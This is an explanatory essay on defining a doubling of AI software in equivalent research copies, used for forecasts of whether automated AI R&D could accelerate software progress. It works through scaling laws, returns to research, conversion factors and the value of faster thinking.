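# Measuring AI software improvement by its effect on further AI research

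## What improves when AI software improves?

AI systems improve when developers give them more computing hardware or find better ways to use the hardware they have. Forecasters call the second kind of improvement software progress. It is hard to measure because it includes several kinds of gains that share no natural scale. A new model may cost less to train or run than the last one, work faster, or do things that no earlier model could do.

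The lack of a scale for measuring software improvement matters most to people who ask whether AI could speed up its own development. Eth and Davidson (2025) proposed one for this purpose in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would. The unit is indirect because it has to combine different kinds of improvement.

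### Hardware and everything else

Hardware is easier to measure than software. Researchers count the floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model, and call the total its training compute. For the most advanced language models, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. More compute alone can greatly improve a model. Eth and Davidson describe OpenAI's GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

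Software is everything else. Eth and Davidson's list includes general ideas, such as training very deep neural networks on large amounts of data, as well as the network's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and techniques for getting good data. It also includes fine-tuning, prompting, and scaffolding, which developers apply to a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training for a role, such as a helpful assistant, and scaffolding is the surrounding program that lets a model use a web browser or links several models into an agent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds techniques that apply while the model runs, like those behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

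Many authors call this whole remainder "algorithmic progress", though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that the phrase is probably a misnomer, since some of the progress comes from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes a large fraction of recent years' supposedly algorithmic gains to data, and proposes modeling compute, algorithms and data as separate terms. Combining algorithms and data does little harm in a forecast of AI doing AI research, because an automated researcher can improve the next model by assembling a better dataset as well as by inventing a better architecture.

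Separating software progress from hardware progress is harder. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the innovations that help equally at every scale gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest may help only in large training runs. If so, some of what is counted as software progress happened because hardware grew, and a forecaster who assumes rapid software progress on fixed hardware should adjust the historical rate downward. Davidson and Houlden lower their own estimate for a similar reason.

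Studies of AI software improvement hold hardware constant because software could improve first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip designs, and more chip factories. Software work is entirely virtual, and its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

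### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run, more capable

Training efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, as a fixed target and counted the training operations that later designs needed to reach it. By 2019 that number had fallen by a factor of 44. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass.

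Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, apply the same idea to text, counting one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. In their data, algorithms improve about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers later models and counts improvements made after the main training run, estimates 16-fold or even 60-fold a year.

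Runtime efficiency concerns how much compute it takes to run a trained model. If runtime efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the model. Eth and Davidson's example is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly gave users the same abilities faster and at lower cost.

Eth and Davidson's example of a capability gain is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in which OpenAI delivered a better model rather than a cheaper one. They acknowledge that more hardware also contributes to such steps. A purer example of software improvement is the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3.5 from a predictor of internet text into the conversational ChatGPT. They ask how to quantify that improvement and have no answer in units of efficiency.

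Yet they think capability gains matter more than efficiency gains, mainly because most of AI's growing economic importance has come from new abilities and little of it from old abilities becoming cheap. That evidence is loose, but Hernandez and Brown reached a similar view with a stronger argument. When a system first reaches some level of performance, there is no earlier compute figure to compare it with, so the efficiency record misses what may have been the largest reduction in compute. Reaching the strength of AlphaGo, the Go program, by simply enlarging DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more, and no efficiency trend includes that factor.

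Hernandez and Brown also helped to establish effective compute, a measure that combines hardware and software progress. It is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some base date. Between 2012 and 2018, physical compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold, and training efficiency on their image task grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a figure they present as speculative. It estimates how far a developer using the methods of 2012 would have had to scale up compute to match the systems of 2018. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same multiplication in earlier forecasting models. Effective compute covers only training, so reducing the compute needed to run a finished model does not change it.

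### The square-root rule

Training costs and running costs are linked, and the link comes from a 2022 result that the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed budget between the size of the model and the amount of text. Size means the number of parameters, *N*, the adjustable numbers in the network. The amount of text is the number of tokens, *D*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. In one of their three analyses they fitted the model's prediction error, *L*, with the formula

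*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Minimising *L* for a fixed budget *C* makes the best *N* grow as *C* to the power β/(α+β), and the best *D* as *C* to the power α/(α+β). The two exponents α and β turn out to be nearly equal, so both powers are close to one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) draws the consequence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. It sits at about 20.

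Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

Running a model takes compute in proportion to its size, *N*. Training it takes compute in proportion to *N* times the amount of training data, *D*. Since *D* grows in proportion to *N*, training compute grows as *N*². If a discovery lets a model *Z* times smaller do the same job, the compute needed falls by a factor of *Z* for running and *Z*² for training. For example, a model half the size of Chinchilla, trained on half as much data, would take about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train instead of 5.9 × 10²³, a quarter as many, and each copy would take half as much compute to run.

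Conversely, under this rule, a training budget *Z* times larger calls for a model only √*Z* times larger. Eth and Davidson estimated that in 2025 the hardware that could train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. Because the compute needed to train a model therefore rises faster than the compute needed to run it, they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

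Training compute grows only approximately with the square of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method puts the exponents for model size and training data at 0.46 and 0.54, so halving the model cuts training compute by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 4. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train small models on far more than the optimal 20 tokens per parameter, which uses more compute in training but produces a model that needs little compute to run. The square relationship still approximately holds if the new ratio stays constant.

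A bigger limitation is that the rule covers only discoveries that shrink the model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, reduce only the compute needed to run a model. Many other improvements reduce training and runtime compute by a similar factor. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training and runtime efficiency to grow at roughly the same pace overall, whereas the rule alone implies that training efficiency would grow twice as fast as runtime efficiency.

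### One gain, several ways to spend it

Eth and Davidson warn in a footnote against adding the rate of efficiency gains to the rate of capability gains to get the total speed of software progress, because a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model with less compute or to train a better model, but cannot use the full gain for both.

Take a discovery that makes every parameter and every token worth two of the old ones. Training efficiency has gone up fourfold. The developer can build a model that matches the old one at half the size, or keep the old size and get a better model, or settle somewhere between. On the square-root rule, with the old model as 1, the choices look like this:

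| How the developer spends the gain | Physical training compute | Effective compute | Cost of running one copy | Copies on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on a cheaper model | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Split evenly | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| All on a better model | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No row has both four times the effective compute and twice the copies, so a forecaster who attributes both gains to the discovery is counting it twice.

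Davidson and Houlden say that doubling training efficiency allows a developer to train a model with twice the effective compute and also to run that model with √2 times less compute. The second saving is real, but it is relative to a developer who reached the same capability by doubling the hardware and so ended up with a model √2 times larger. The new model takes as much compute to run as the old one.

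Some improvements do combine. For instance, a better quantisation method could reduce the compute needed to run a model whose training gain had gone entirely into capability. The total is therefore neither the sum of the two rates nor the larger of them, so Eth and Davidson give only a lower bound. They say software advances at least as fast as efficiency alone, and likely a good deal faster. A more precise estimate requires knowing how many more models a better model is worth.

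### When AI does the research

The forecasts that need this exchange rate begin when AI research is fully automated. Eth and Davidson call the systems that reach this point ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". These systems can do every task in AI research and development, and could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. ASARA is a higher standard than automated programming. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

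Automating "every task" doesn't specify how much research labour the AI supplies. A company could replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. They acknowledge that this is a compromise. If they had chosen a weaker definition, such as a tenfold rise in labour, their simulated acceleration would start slowly and miss the effect of growing hardware, which their model leaves out. If they had chosen a stronger one, such as a 100,000-fold rise, much of the acceleration would have happened before the forecast began. Their median guess is that the 900-fold rise in labour would initially speed up software progress only eightfold.

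Real systems will not resemble 30 fast humans, because they will be far better than people at some tasks and barely adequate at others. In another footnote, Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as whatever AI affects the pace of progress as much as those 30 fast copies would, so even the starting point depends on converting one kind of AI labour into another.

Forecasters want to know whether, once AI does the research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model on fixed hardware. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs grows. But if the second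 doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes only 50% more papers than the one before, progress keeps speeding up.

The AIs in this example improve only by becoming cheaper, so the forecaster can count them. Real AIs would also become more capable and faster, so the forecaster would have to decide how many ordinary copies a better one is worth before doing the same calculation.

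## How is a doubling of software defined, and why in terms of running more copies?

Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software in a footnote, starting from an improvement that a company can count. If the company becomes able to run twice as many instances of all its AIs, and the AIs are no more capable than before, its software has doubled. A gain in capability also counts as a doubling if, once AI does all the research, it would improve the company's ability to make research progress as much as having twice as many AI researchers would. This definition determines how many ordinary copies a better AI is worth, although Eth and Davidson do not give a number. They describe it as "just a choice about how to define the units", and concede that while people still do part of the research, the definition is "admittedly, murkier".

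Davidson and Houlden restated the definition in August 2025 and extended it to gains in thinking speed. In their version, an improvement doubles software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. They say applying the rule requires "speculative assumptions" about what a better model is worth.

Suppose a company uses 100,000 copies of a model as its research staff, and they find a fine-tuning method that makes each copy better at choosing experiments and no more expensive to run. A forecaster values the method by estimating how many copies of the old model would have brought research to the same pace. The method doubled software if that number is 200,000, and multiplied it by 1.5 if the number is 150,000.

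In symbols, let *V*(old, *x*) be the pace of research when *x* copies of the old model do it, and *V*(new, *x*) the pace with *x* copies of the new one, while everything else that research depends on stays the same. If a given stock of chips can run *n* copies of the old model or *n*₁ copies of the new one, the improvement multiplies software by *m* when

*V*(new, *n*₁) = *V*(old, *m* × *n*)

If an improvement only lowers running costs, the work of each copy is unchanged, so *m* is *n*₁ divided by *n*. If it only raises capability, the number of copies is unchanged and *m* comes entirely from their better work. Many improvements do both, and the rule still gives them a single number. The rule also prevents double counting when a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to make either a cheaper model or a better one. Each option has its own *m*, and a company that cared only about faster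 research would choose the one with the highest *m*.

The equation requires only that two paces be equal, so they can be measured in any unit. This keeps the definition from being circular, because a forecaster would already need a unit of software to say how fast software was improving.

### Useful thinking and the pace of progress

Eth and Davidson write of AI's "cognitive output" in their main text, but of the ability to make research progress in their footnote. Davidson and Houlden use the pace of AI progress. One improvement can change these three quantities by different amounts.

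Cognitive output is the total useful thinking that all the AIs do, not the amount of text they generate. Eth and Davidson imagine an early research AI that needs thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million such AIs would have the cognitive output of only a few thousand experts, but running twice as many would still double that output.

Doubling the number of copies less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts and share a limited supply of computation for testing their ideas. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, doubling the number of copies makes software progress only about 23% faster, and doubling the pace would take about ten times as many copies. A discovery that makes research about 23% faster, not twice as fast, therefore counts as a full doubling of software.

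This gap matters little for the definition, because every wording compares the improvement with a doubling of copies. An improvement that works only by adding useful thinking gets the same value under all of them. The wordings give different values to improvements that help research in another way. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms also make experiments need less computation, so the same chips can test more ideas. Research then speeds up even if no AI thinks better or faster, and only a definition in terms of progress counts that gain. Davidson and Houlden's own model holds computation for experiments constant and lets software affect research only through AI labour, so the wordings agree within the model.

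Outside the model, the pace of research is probably a better criterion than cognitive output. A company could in principle observe its pace, but no one can observe cognitive output except through what it achieves.

Copies are a useful unit because after full automation they are the research staff. They also give software and hardware a common measure, because buying twice as many chips to run the AIs doubles the number of copies too. Among the alternatives, a benchmark score has no natural doubling, since a model that scores 60% can't double its score, and effective compute leaves out what a model costs to run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses nearly the same unit, with people as the reference. It measures an AI's efficiency by the hours of human-equivalent research that a given number of operations yields, then multiplies that efficiency by the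 available compute to get total research effort.

### The toy model

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, each AI writes one paper a month and improves only by taking less compute to run, so there are no other improvements to convert into an equivalent number of copies. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency grows.

| Papers needed for each doubling | AIs at work | Months each doubling takes | Result |
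|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Progress accelerates |

Every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs, so if the next doubling needs *g* times as many papers as the last, it takes *g*/2 times as long. If *g* is 3, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and if *g* is 1.5, it takes three quarters as long. When *g* is 2, the work grows at the same rate as the workforce, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

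In the accelerating case the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum:

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Taken literally, the model fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. Eth and Davidson don't believe this could really happen. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. The eight-month limit means only that nothing in the toy model stops the acceleration.

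This argument uses only one fact about the AIs, that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. The argument still applies if AIs also become more capable, because the definition counts a gain as a doubling exactly when it helps research as much as doubling the workforce would.

### Returns to software research

Outside the toy model there are no standard papers to count, so Eth and Davidson describe the difficulty of research with one number, the returns to software research, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work the field has ever done) doubles. Davidson and Houlden use the same quantity and write it *r*_cog in the current web version of their paper.

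The ratio between one doubling time and the next follows in a few steps. If doubling the total effort doubles software *r* times, one doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of the total. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling of software requires the same proportional growth from a starting total that is already 2^(1/*r*) times larger, so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work. By the definition of the unit, twice the workforce is now available to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce gives

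next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before, so growth is exponential. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^1.43, or 2.69, times as much work as the one before. Half of that is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. At *r* = 3, each doubling takes only 1.26 times as much work as the one before, and 63% as long.

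Eth and Davidson convert these ratios into durations by assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With *r* = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year even though progress slows throughout. With *r* = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if *r* never fell, an infinite series of doublings would take less than three months in total.

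The toy model fits the same formula if the field starts with the right number of papers already written. If it starts with one paper and successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 more, the total rises to 3, 9 and 27. Each doubling then takes a tripling of cumulative work, so *r* is about 0.63. If it starts with four papers and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 more, the total rises to 6, 9 and 13.5. Cumulative work then grows by a factor of only 1.5 per doubling, so *r* is about 1.7.

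Using one number to describe returns over many doublings is a substantial assumption. Eth and Davidson argue that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. Steady exponential progress should therefore need exponentially growing effort, though there is no reason for the two to grow at the same rate. They also cite solar panels and transistors, whose cost has fallen for decades by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In the economy as a whole, research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, with income growing more slowly. Much of this evidence is indirect, since learning to manufacture something cheaply isn't the same as research. Eth and Davidson admit that their analysis could be overturned if the assumption is wrong.

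*r* also can't stay constant indefinitely. Once software reaches the physical limits of what a given stock of hardware can do, more research achieves nothing and *r* is zero. Davidson and Houlden model the approach to that limit by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* each time software doubles, so *r* eventually falls below 1 and any acceleration turns into a slowdown. They acknowledge that the real decline in *r* could come much earlier or much later.

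### The law of motion

The formula for successive doubling times assumes that ten AIs working for one month achieve as much as one AI working for ten. Eth and Davidson call this unrealistic. Davidson and Houlden drop the assumption and also include the computation that experiments need. Their model has three equations:

Ṡ = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

*R* = (*bL*)^α × (*cC*)^(1−α)

*L* = *dS*

*S* is the level of software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it rises. *R* is the total research input, which combines AI labour, *L*, with computation for experiments, *C*. The model holds *C* constant. The exponent α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The exponent λ is the parallel penalty, which is below 1 because twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how much harder improvements become to find as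 software gets better. The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* match the model to the initial speed of progress.

The second equation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1. Under that assumption, every doubling of labour helps by the same percentage, even though the supply of computation stays fixed.

The first equation adapts a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to fit that law to data and note that researchers have since applied it to particular technologies such as computing hardware, crops and medicines. Jones's version has one research input, while Davidson and Houlden's has two.

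The third equation, *L* = *dS*, holds partly because AI has automated AI research, which is the reason Davidson and Houlden give, and partly because of how *S* is measured. When the research staff consists of AIs, the amount of labour on fixed hardware depends on software quality but isn't necessarily proportional to it. If *S* measured training efficiency, doubling it might triple the useful labour or raise it by only half, and a forecaster would have to find out which. Labour is proportional to *S* because *S* counts equivalent copies. A doubling of *S* is defined as any improvement that helps as much as doubling the number of copies, and doubling the copies doubles the labour.

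The uncertainty about better models remains, as uncertainty about β. A forecaster who thinks each new generation of models is worth many extra copies will count more doublings of software in the historical record for the same amount of human research. Each doubling will then look easier to achieve, so the forecaster will estimate a lower β.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate of software:

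Ṡ/*S* = constant × *S*^(λα − β)

Improvement in software therefore has two opposite effects on further progress. It adds labour, which raises the growth rate through the term λα, and it uses up the easier discoveries, which lowers the growth rate through β. Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden define *r* as λα/β, so that acceleration again requires *r* to be above 1, and they write *p* for λα. The ratio of successive doubling times becomes

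next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Setting *p* to 1, which removes both the parallel penalty and the need for experiments, gives Eth and Davidson's formula. A smaller *p* leaves the threshold unchanged but weakens the effect of being above or below it. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which make *p* 0.3 and *r* 1.2. Lowering *p* from 1 to 0.3 means that with an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last instead of 35%, and with an *r* of 3, it takes 87% as long instead of 63%. At their median *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress accelerates slightly.

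The "pace of AI progress" can be used to measure a doubling of software only if the old AIs and the new ones are compared on the same remaining problems, a condition the phrase leaves unstated. With the same median values, the extra labour from a doubling would by itself raise the growth rate by 23%. But the remaining discoveries are harder, so the growth rate that a company would actually see rises by only about 3.5%. If the company compared this 3.5% with the 23% that twice as many copies would have given it on the old problems, it would wrongly conclude that software had risen by far less than a doubling. Eth and Davidson's phrase about the ability to make research progress fits a comparison on the same problems more naturally.

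### What follows from changing the unit

Most historical data on software concern training efficiency, so forecasters often have an *r* in that unit and need one in equivalent copies. Let *T* stand for training efficiency, and suppose that software in equivalent copies is

*S* = *T*^*k*

The exponent *k* is the conversion factor, the number of doublings of equivalent copies that one doubling of training efficiency is worth. If a doubling of cumulative research doubles *T* some number of times, which we can call *r*_T, it doubles *S* by *k* times that number. So

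*r*_S = *k* × *r*_T

The threshold for acceleration is *r*_S = 1, or equivalently *r*_T = 1/*k*. Each doubling of training efficiency multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^(1/*r*_T) and the equivalent workforce by 2^*k*. Ignoring the parallel penalty and the need for experiments, each doubling of *T* takes 2^(1/*r*_T − *k*) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster only if *r*_T is above 1/*k*.

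A historical figure of 1.5 for *r*_T can imply that progress will slow down or speed up, depending on *k*. If developers spend every gain on shrinking their models, the square-root rule makes *k* one half, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency allows only twice as many copies. The threshold for *r*_T is then 2, and *r*_S is 0.75. Progress slows, with each doubling of training efficiency taking 12% longer than the last. If better models are valuable enough to make *k* equal to 2, the figure that Davidson and Houlden adopt, the threshold is one half and *r*_S is 3. Each doubling of training efficiency then takes about 40% as long as the last.

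The measured speed of progress also depends on the unit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, over the same recent years, training efficiency doubled every six months and software doubled every three months.

Once *k* is fixed, though, the choice of unit doesn't affect the forecast. A forecaster who works in training efficiency, with labour rising as *T*^*k* and a threshold of 1/*k*, will predict the same number of copies on the same date as one who works in equivalent copies. Errors arise when *r* is in one unit and the threshold is in another. Epoch AI warns of this in its own results, which include returns for computer vision, measured in training efficiency, and for reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error), measured by how much data a system needs. Its chart marks *r* = 1 with a dashed line for all of them, but Epoch AI says the line doesn't always have much significance,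 because neither measure exactly matches the efficiency of running AIs.

Eth and Davidson nevertheless treat an *r* above 1 for training efficiency as a "rough indicator" that progress would accelerate. This assumes that the conversion factor *k* is at least about 1. They cite OpenAI's finding of similar doubling times for image recognition systems, 16 months for training efficiency and 15 months for runtime efficiency. If runtime efficiency improves as fast as training efficiency, a doubling of training efficiency comes with about twice as many copies, even without counting the value of better models. They add that the case for acceleration is stronger if larger models help research more than cheaper ones do. This is reasonable support for a rough indicator, but it rests on one kind of AI system over a few years, and they call for more research on how the two efficiencies are related.

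Computer chess provides an example of a better-founded conversion. Developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish record each improvement in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Epoch AI converts those points into the extra computation time that would have strengthened the program by the same amount. The definition of software in equivalent copies similarly expresses a gain in quality as the number of extra copies that would have had the same effect. But for Stockfish, the relationship between computation and playing strength has already been measured, so the conversion doesn't have to rest on a guess.

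Statistical fit can rule out some units, but it can't determine *k*. Erdil and colleagues say Jones's law suits a measure of output if exponentially growing research should eventually make that measure grow exponentially too. They suggest this test for deciding whether to put a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential into the equation. It would exclude plain Elo points if they rise by a constant amount each time computation doubles. But if training efficiency grows exponentially, so do its square and its square root. All three fit the law equally well, with a different *r* for each, so a forecaster has to estimate *k* from evidence about how much research benefits from better models.

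## How many extra copies is a smarter or faster model worth?

Davidson and Houlden set the conversion factor *k* at 2, which means that doubling training efficiency helps a company's research as much as running four times as many copies of its old model. Most of that value comes from the model being better, and only a little from it being cheaper, so *k* depends on how much a better researcher is worth.

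### From training efficiency to copies

Davidson and Houlden derive *k* in a footnote from a quantity they call *N*. When a developer doubles the compute that goes into training a model, the better model does more useful work for each operation it takes to run. *N* is the number of times that output per operation doubles. A developer who doubles training efficiency can double a model's effective compute without buying any chips, and so gets the same *N* doublings. That developer can also run the model on √2 times less compute, which is worth another half a doubling. So

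*k* = *N* + 0.5

The extra half is a saving in computation only relative to doubling the training hardware, which produces a larger model. If each copy of the better model does the work of four old copies but takes √2 times as many operations to run, output per operation rises by 4/√2, or about 2.8 times. This is one and a half doublings, so *N* is 1.5. Better software achieves the same improvement without a larger model, so output per operation rises fourfold, which is two doublings. Adding the half to *N* therefore corrects for the extra computation needed to run the larger model.

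If a study instead compares models that cost the same to run, there is no such cost to cancel, and *k* equals *N*. In his online comments, Davidson says the evidence shows that doubling training compute doubles output per operation one to two times, which fits the version in which the model grows. The choice of version matters because without the adjustment of one half, Davidson and Houlden's *k* would be 1.5.

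Their evidence for *N* comes from toy machine learning experiments, which put *k* at about 1.7 (an *N* of 1.2), and studies of human productivity, which put *k* at about 2.5 (an *N* of 2). They trust the experiments somewhat more and settle on a *k* of 2, just under the midpoint. One doubling of training efficiency gives 3.2 times as many equivalent copies if *k* is 1.7 and 5.7 times as many if *k* is 2.5. The gap compounds with each doubling, so a thousandfold gain in training efficiency gives about 126,000 times as many equivalent copies at the lower *k* and 32 million times as many at the higher.

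An experimenter can measure *N* directly in a small system because they control both training compute and running compute. They train one system for longer, give a less-trained one more compute to run with, and find where the two perform equally well. An *N* of 1.2 means that ten times the training replaces about 16 times the running compute. The comparison is clean, but it may not carry over to extra research copies, which work in parallel on different problems and produce ideas that mostly are not scored until an experiment has run. A toy task has a score, and the extra running compute may go into thinking longer about one problem.

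The exchange may also hold only over a limited range. Davidson used it in an earlier report on how quickly AI might advance. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, by an unnamed reviewer of that report, quotes him as finding empirical support for at least a few orders of magnitude, but no more without additional tricks. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis allowed for about three orders of magnitude. A forecast that applies the same *k* to a million-fold gain therefore goes well beyond the range the experiments cover.

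Human productivity gives a less direct comparison, but one closer to the effect on research that we want to measure. Davidson looks at how much more a slightly more able person gets done, works out how many ordinary people would have the same effect, and assumes that every further step in ability helps by the same proportion. As an illustration, he supposes that raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation is worth tripling their number. Someone one standard deviation above the average outperforms about 84% of people. To use this method, a forecaster also needs to estimate how many standard deviations a given increase in training compute adds, and human data can't provide that estimate.

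A figure based on individual output could understate *k*, because two researchers duplicate some of each other's work. One researcher who gets through twice as much is therefore worth more than two ordinary researchers. This wouldn't be true of packing boxes, where output adds up and a worker who does twice as much is worth two workers.

### Faster thinking

The same reasoning applies more exactly to speed. Davidson and Houlden treat speed and the number of researchers separately in one of their estimates of how much full automation would initially accelerate software progress. With α at 0.5 and the parallel penalty λ at 0.6, 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Researchers who think 30 times as fast multiply it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes multiply it by 15.

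The parallel penalty lowers the value of extra copies but not of extra speed, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate their own work and can use each result before choosing the next step. The need for computation to run experiments, which α represents, limits the gains from both.

To convert a speed gain of *s* into copies, a forecaster finds the number *m* that would raise the pace equally:

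*m*^(λα) = *s*^α, so *m* = *s*^(1/λ)

α cancels, so only the parallel penalty remains. With λ at 0.6, doubling the speed is worth as much as having 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as many copies, and thinking 30 times as fast is worth as much as having about 290 times as many. Davidson and Houlden's 30 copies per researcher, each running at 30 times human speed, are therefore equivalent to about 8,700 copies at human speed, although they supply only 900 times as much labour.

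Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about λ. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, used 0.7 in a related estimate. Commenting on it, Davidson preferred about 0.4 and mentioned that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the Epoch AI estimates of returns, might see some evidence for values as low as 0.2. The value of speed in copies is very sensitive to the choice:

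| Parallel penalty λ | Copies worth as much as a doubling of speed | Rise in pace from doubling the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as many | 27% |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times as many | 23% |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as many | 15% |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | 7% |

Doubling the speed raises the pace by 41% in every row. Speed looks more valuable at the bottom of the table only because extra copies add so little there.

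Thinking speed also covers more than the rate at which a model produces text. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that around full automation a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers at 50 times human speed. Only a factor of five comes from direct speed. He multiplies this by three for working all hours without tiring, by two for better coordination, and by two for varying the compute spent on each task and handing some of the work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. Some of these gains, especially coordination, could equally be treated as a smaller parallel penalty, and a forecaster who did both would count them twice.

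### Pricing the tokens instead

Greenblatt had earlier tried to get from training efficiency to research labour without asking how much smarter the model becomes. In *Appendix: Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*, attached to an online comment, he asks how much cheaper, faster and more useful each token becomes when algorithms improve. Research labour then grows by roughly

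(reduction in cost)^0.7 × (increase in speed)^0.3 × (increase in productivity per token)

The formula expresses gains as an equivalent increase in how fast employees work, so a gain in productivity per token counts in full. With cheaper tokens, the company can run more copies, but these suffer the parallel penalty, whose exponent he takes as 0.7. Speed gets an exponent of only 0.3 because the formula holds the cost of each token fixed. A copy that produces tokens twice as fast therefore uses twice as much compute, and the same chips can run only half as many copies. The company gains a factor of 2 from speed but loses a factor of 2^0.7 from having half as many copies, for a net gain of 2^0.3.

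He then needs to relate improvements in training to improvements in running costs. He thinks it is usually somewhat easier to make an existing capability cheaper to run than to get more out of the compute in a leading training run. He guesses that doubling training efficiency is as hard as cutting running costs 2.38-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.25. He says he is "pretty confused" about the exponent and finds anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. Speed is harder to improve than running costs because a network's layers have to compute one after another. He assumes speed grows with the cube root of the cost reduction.

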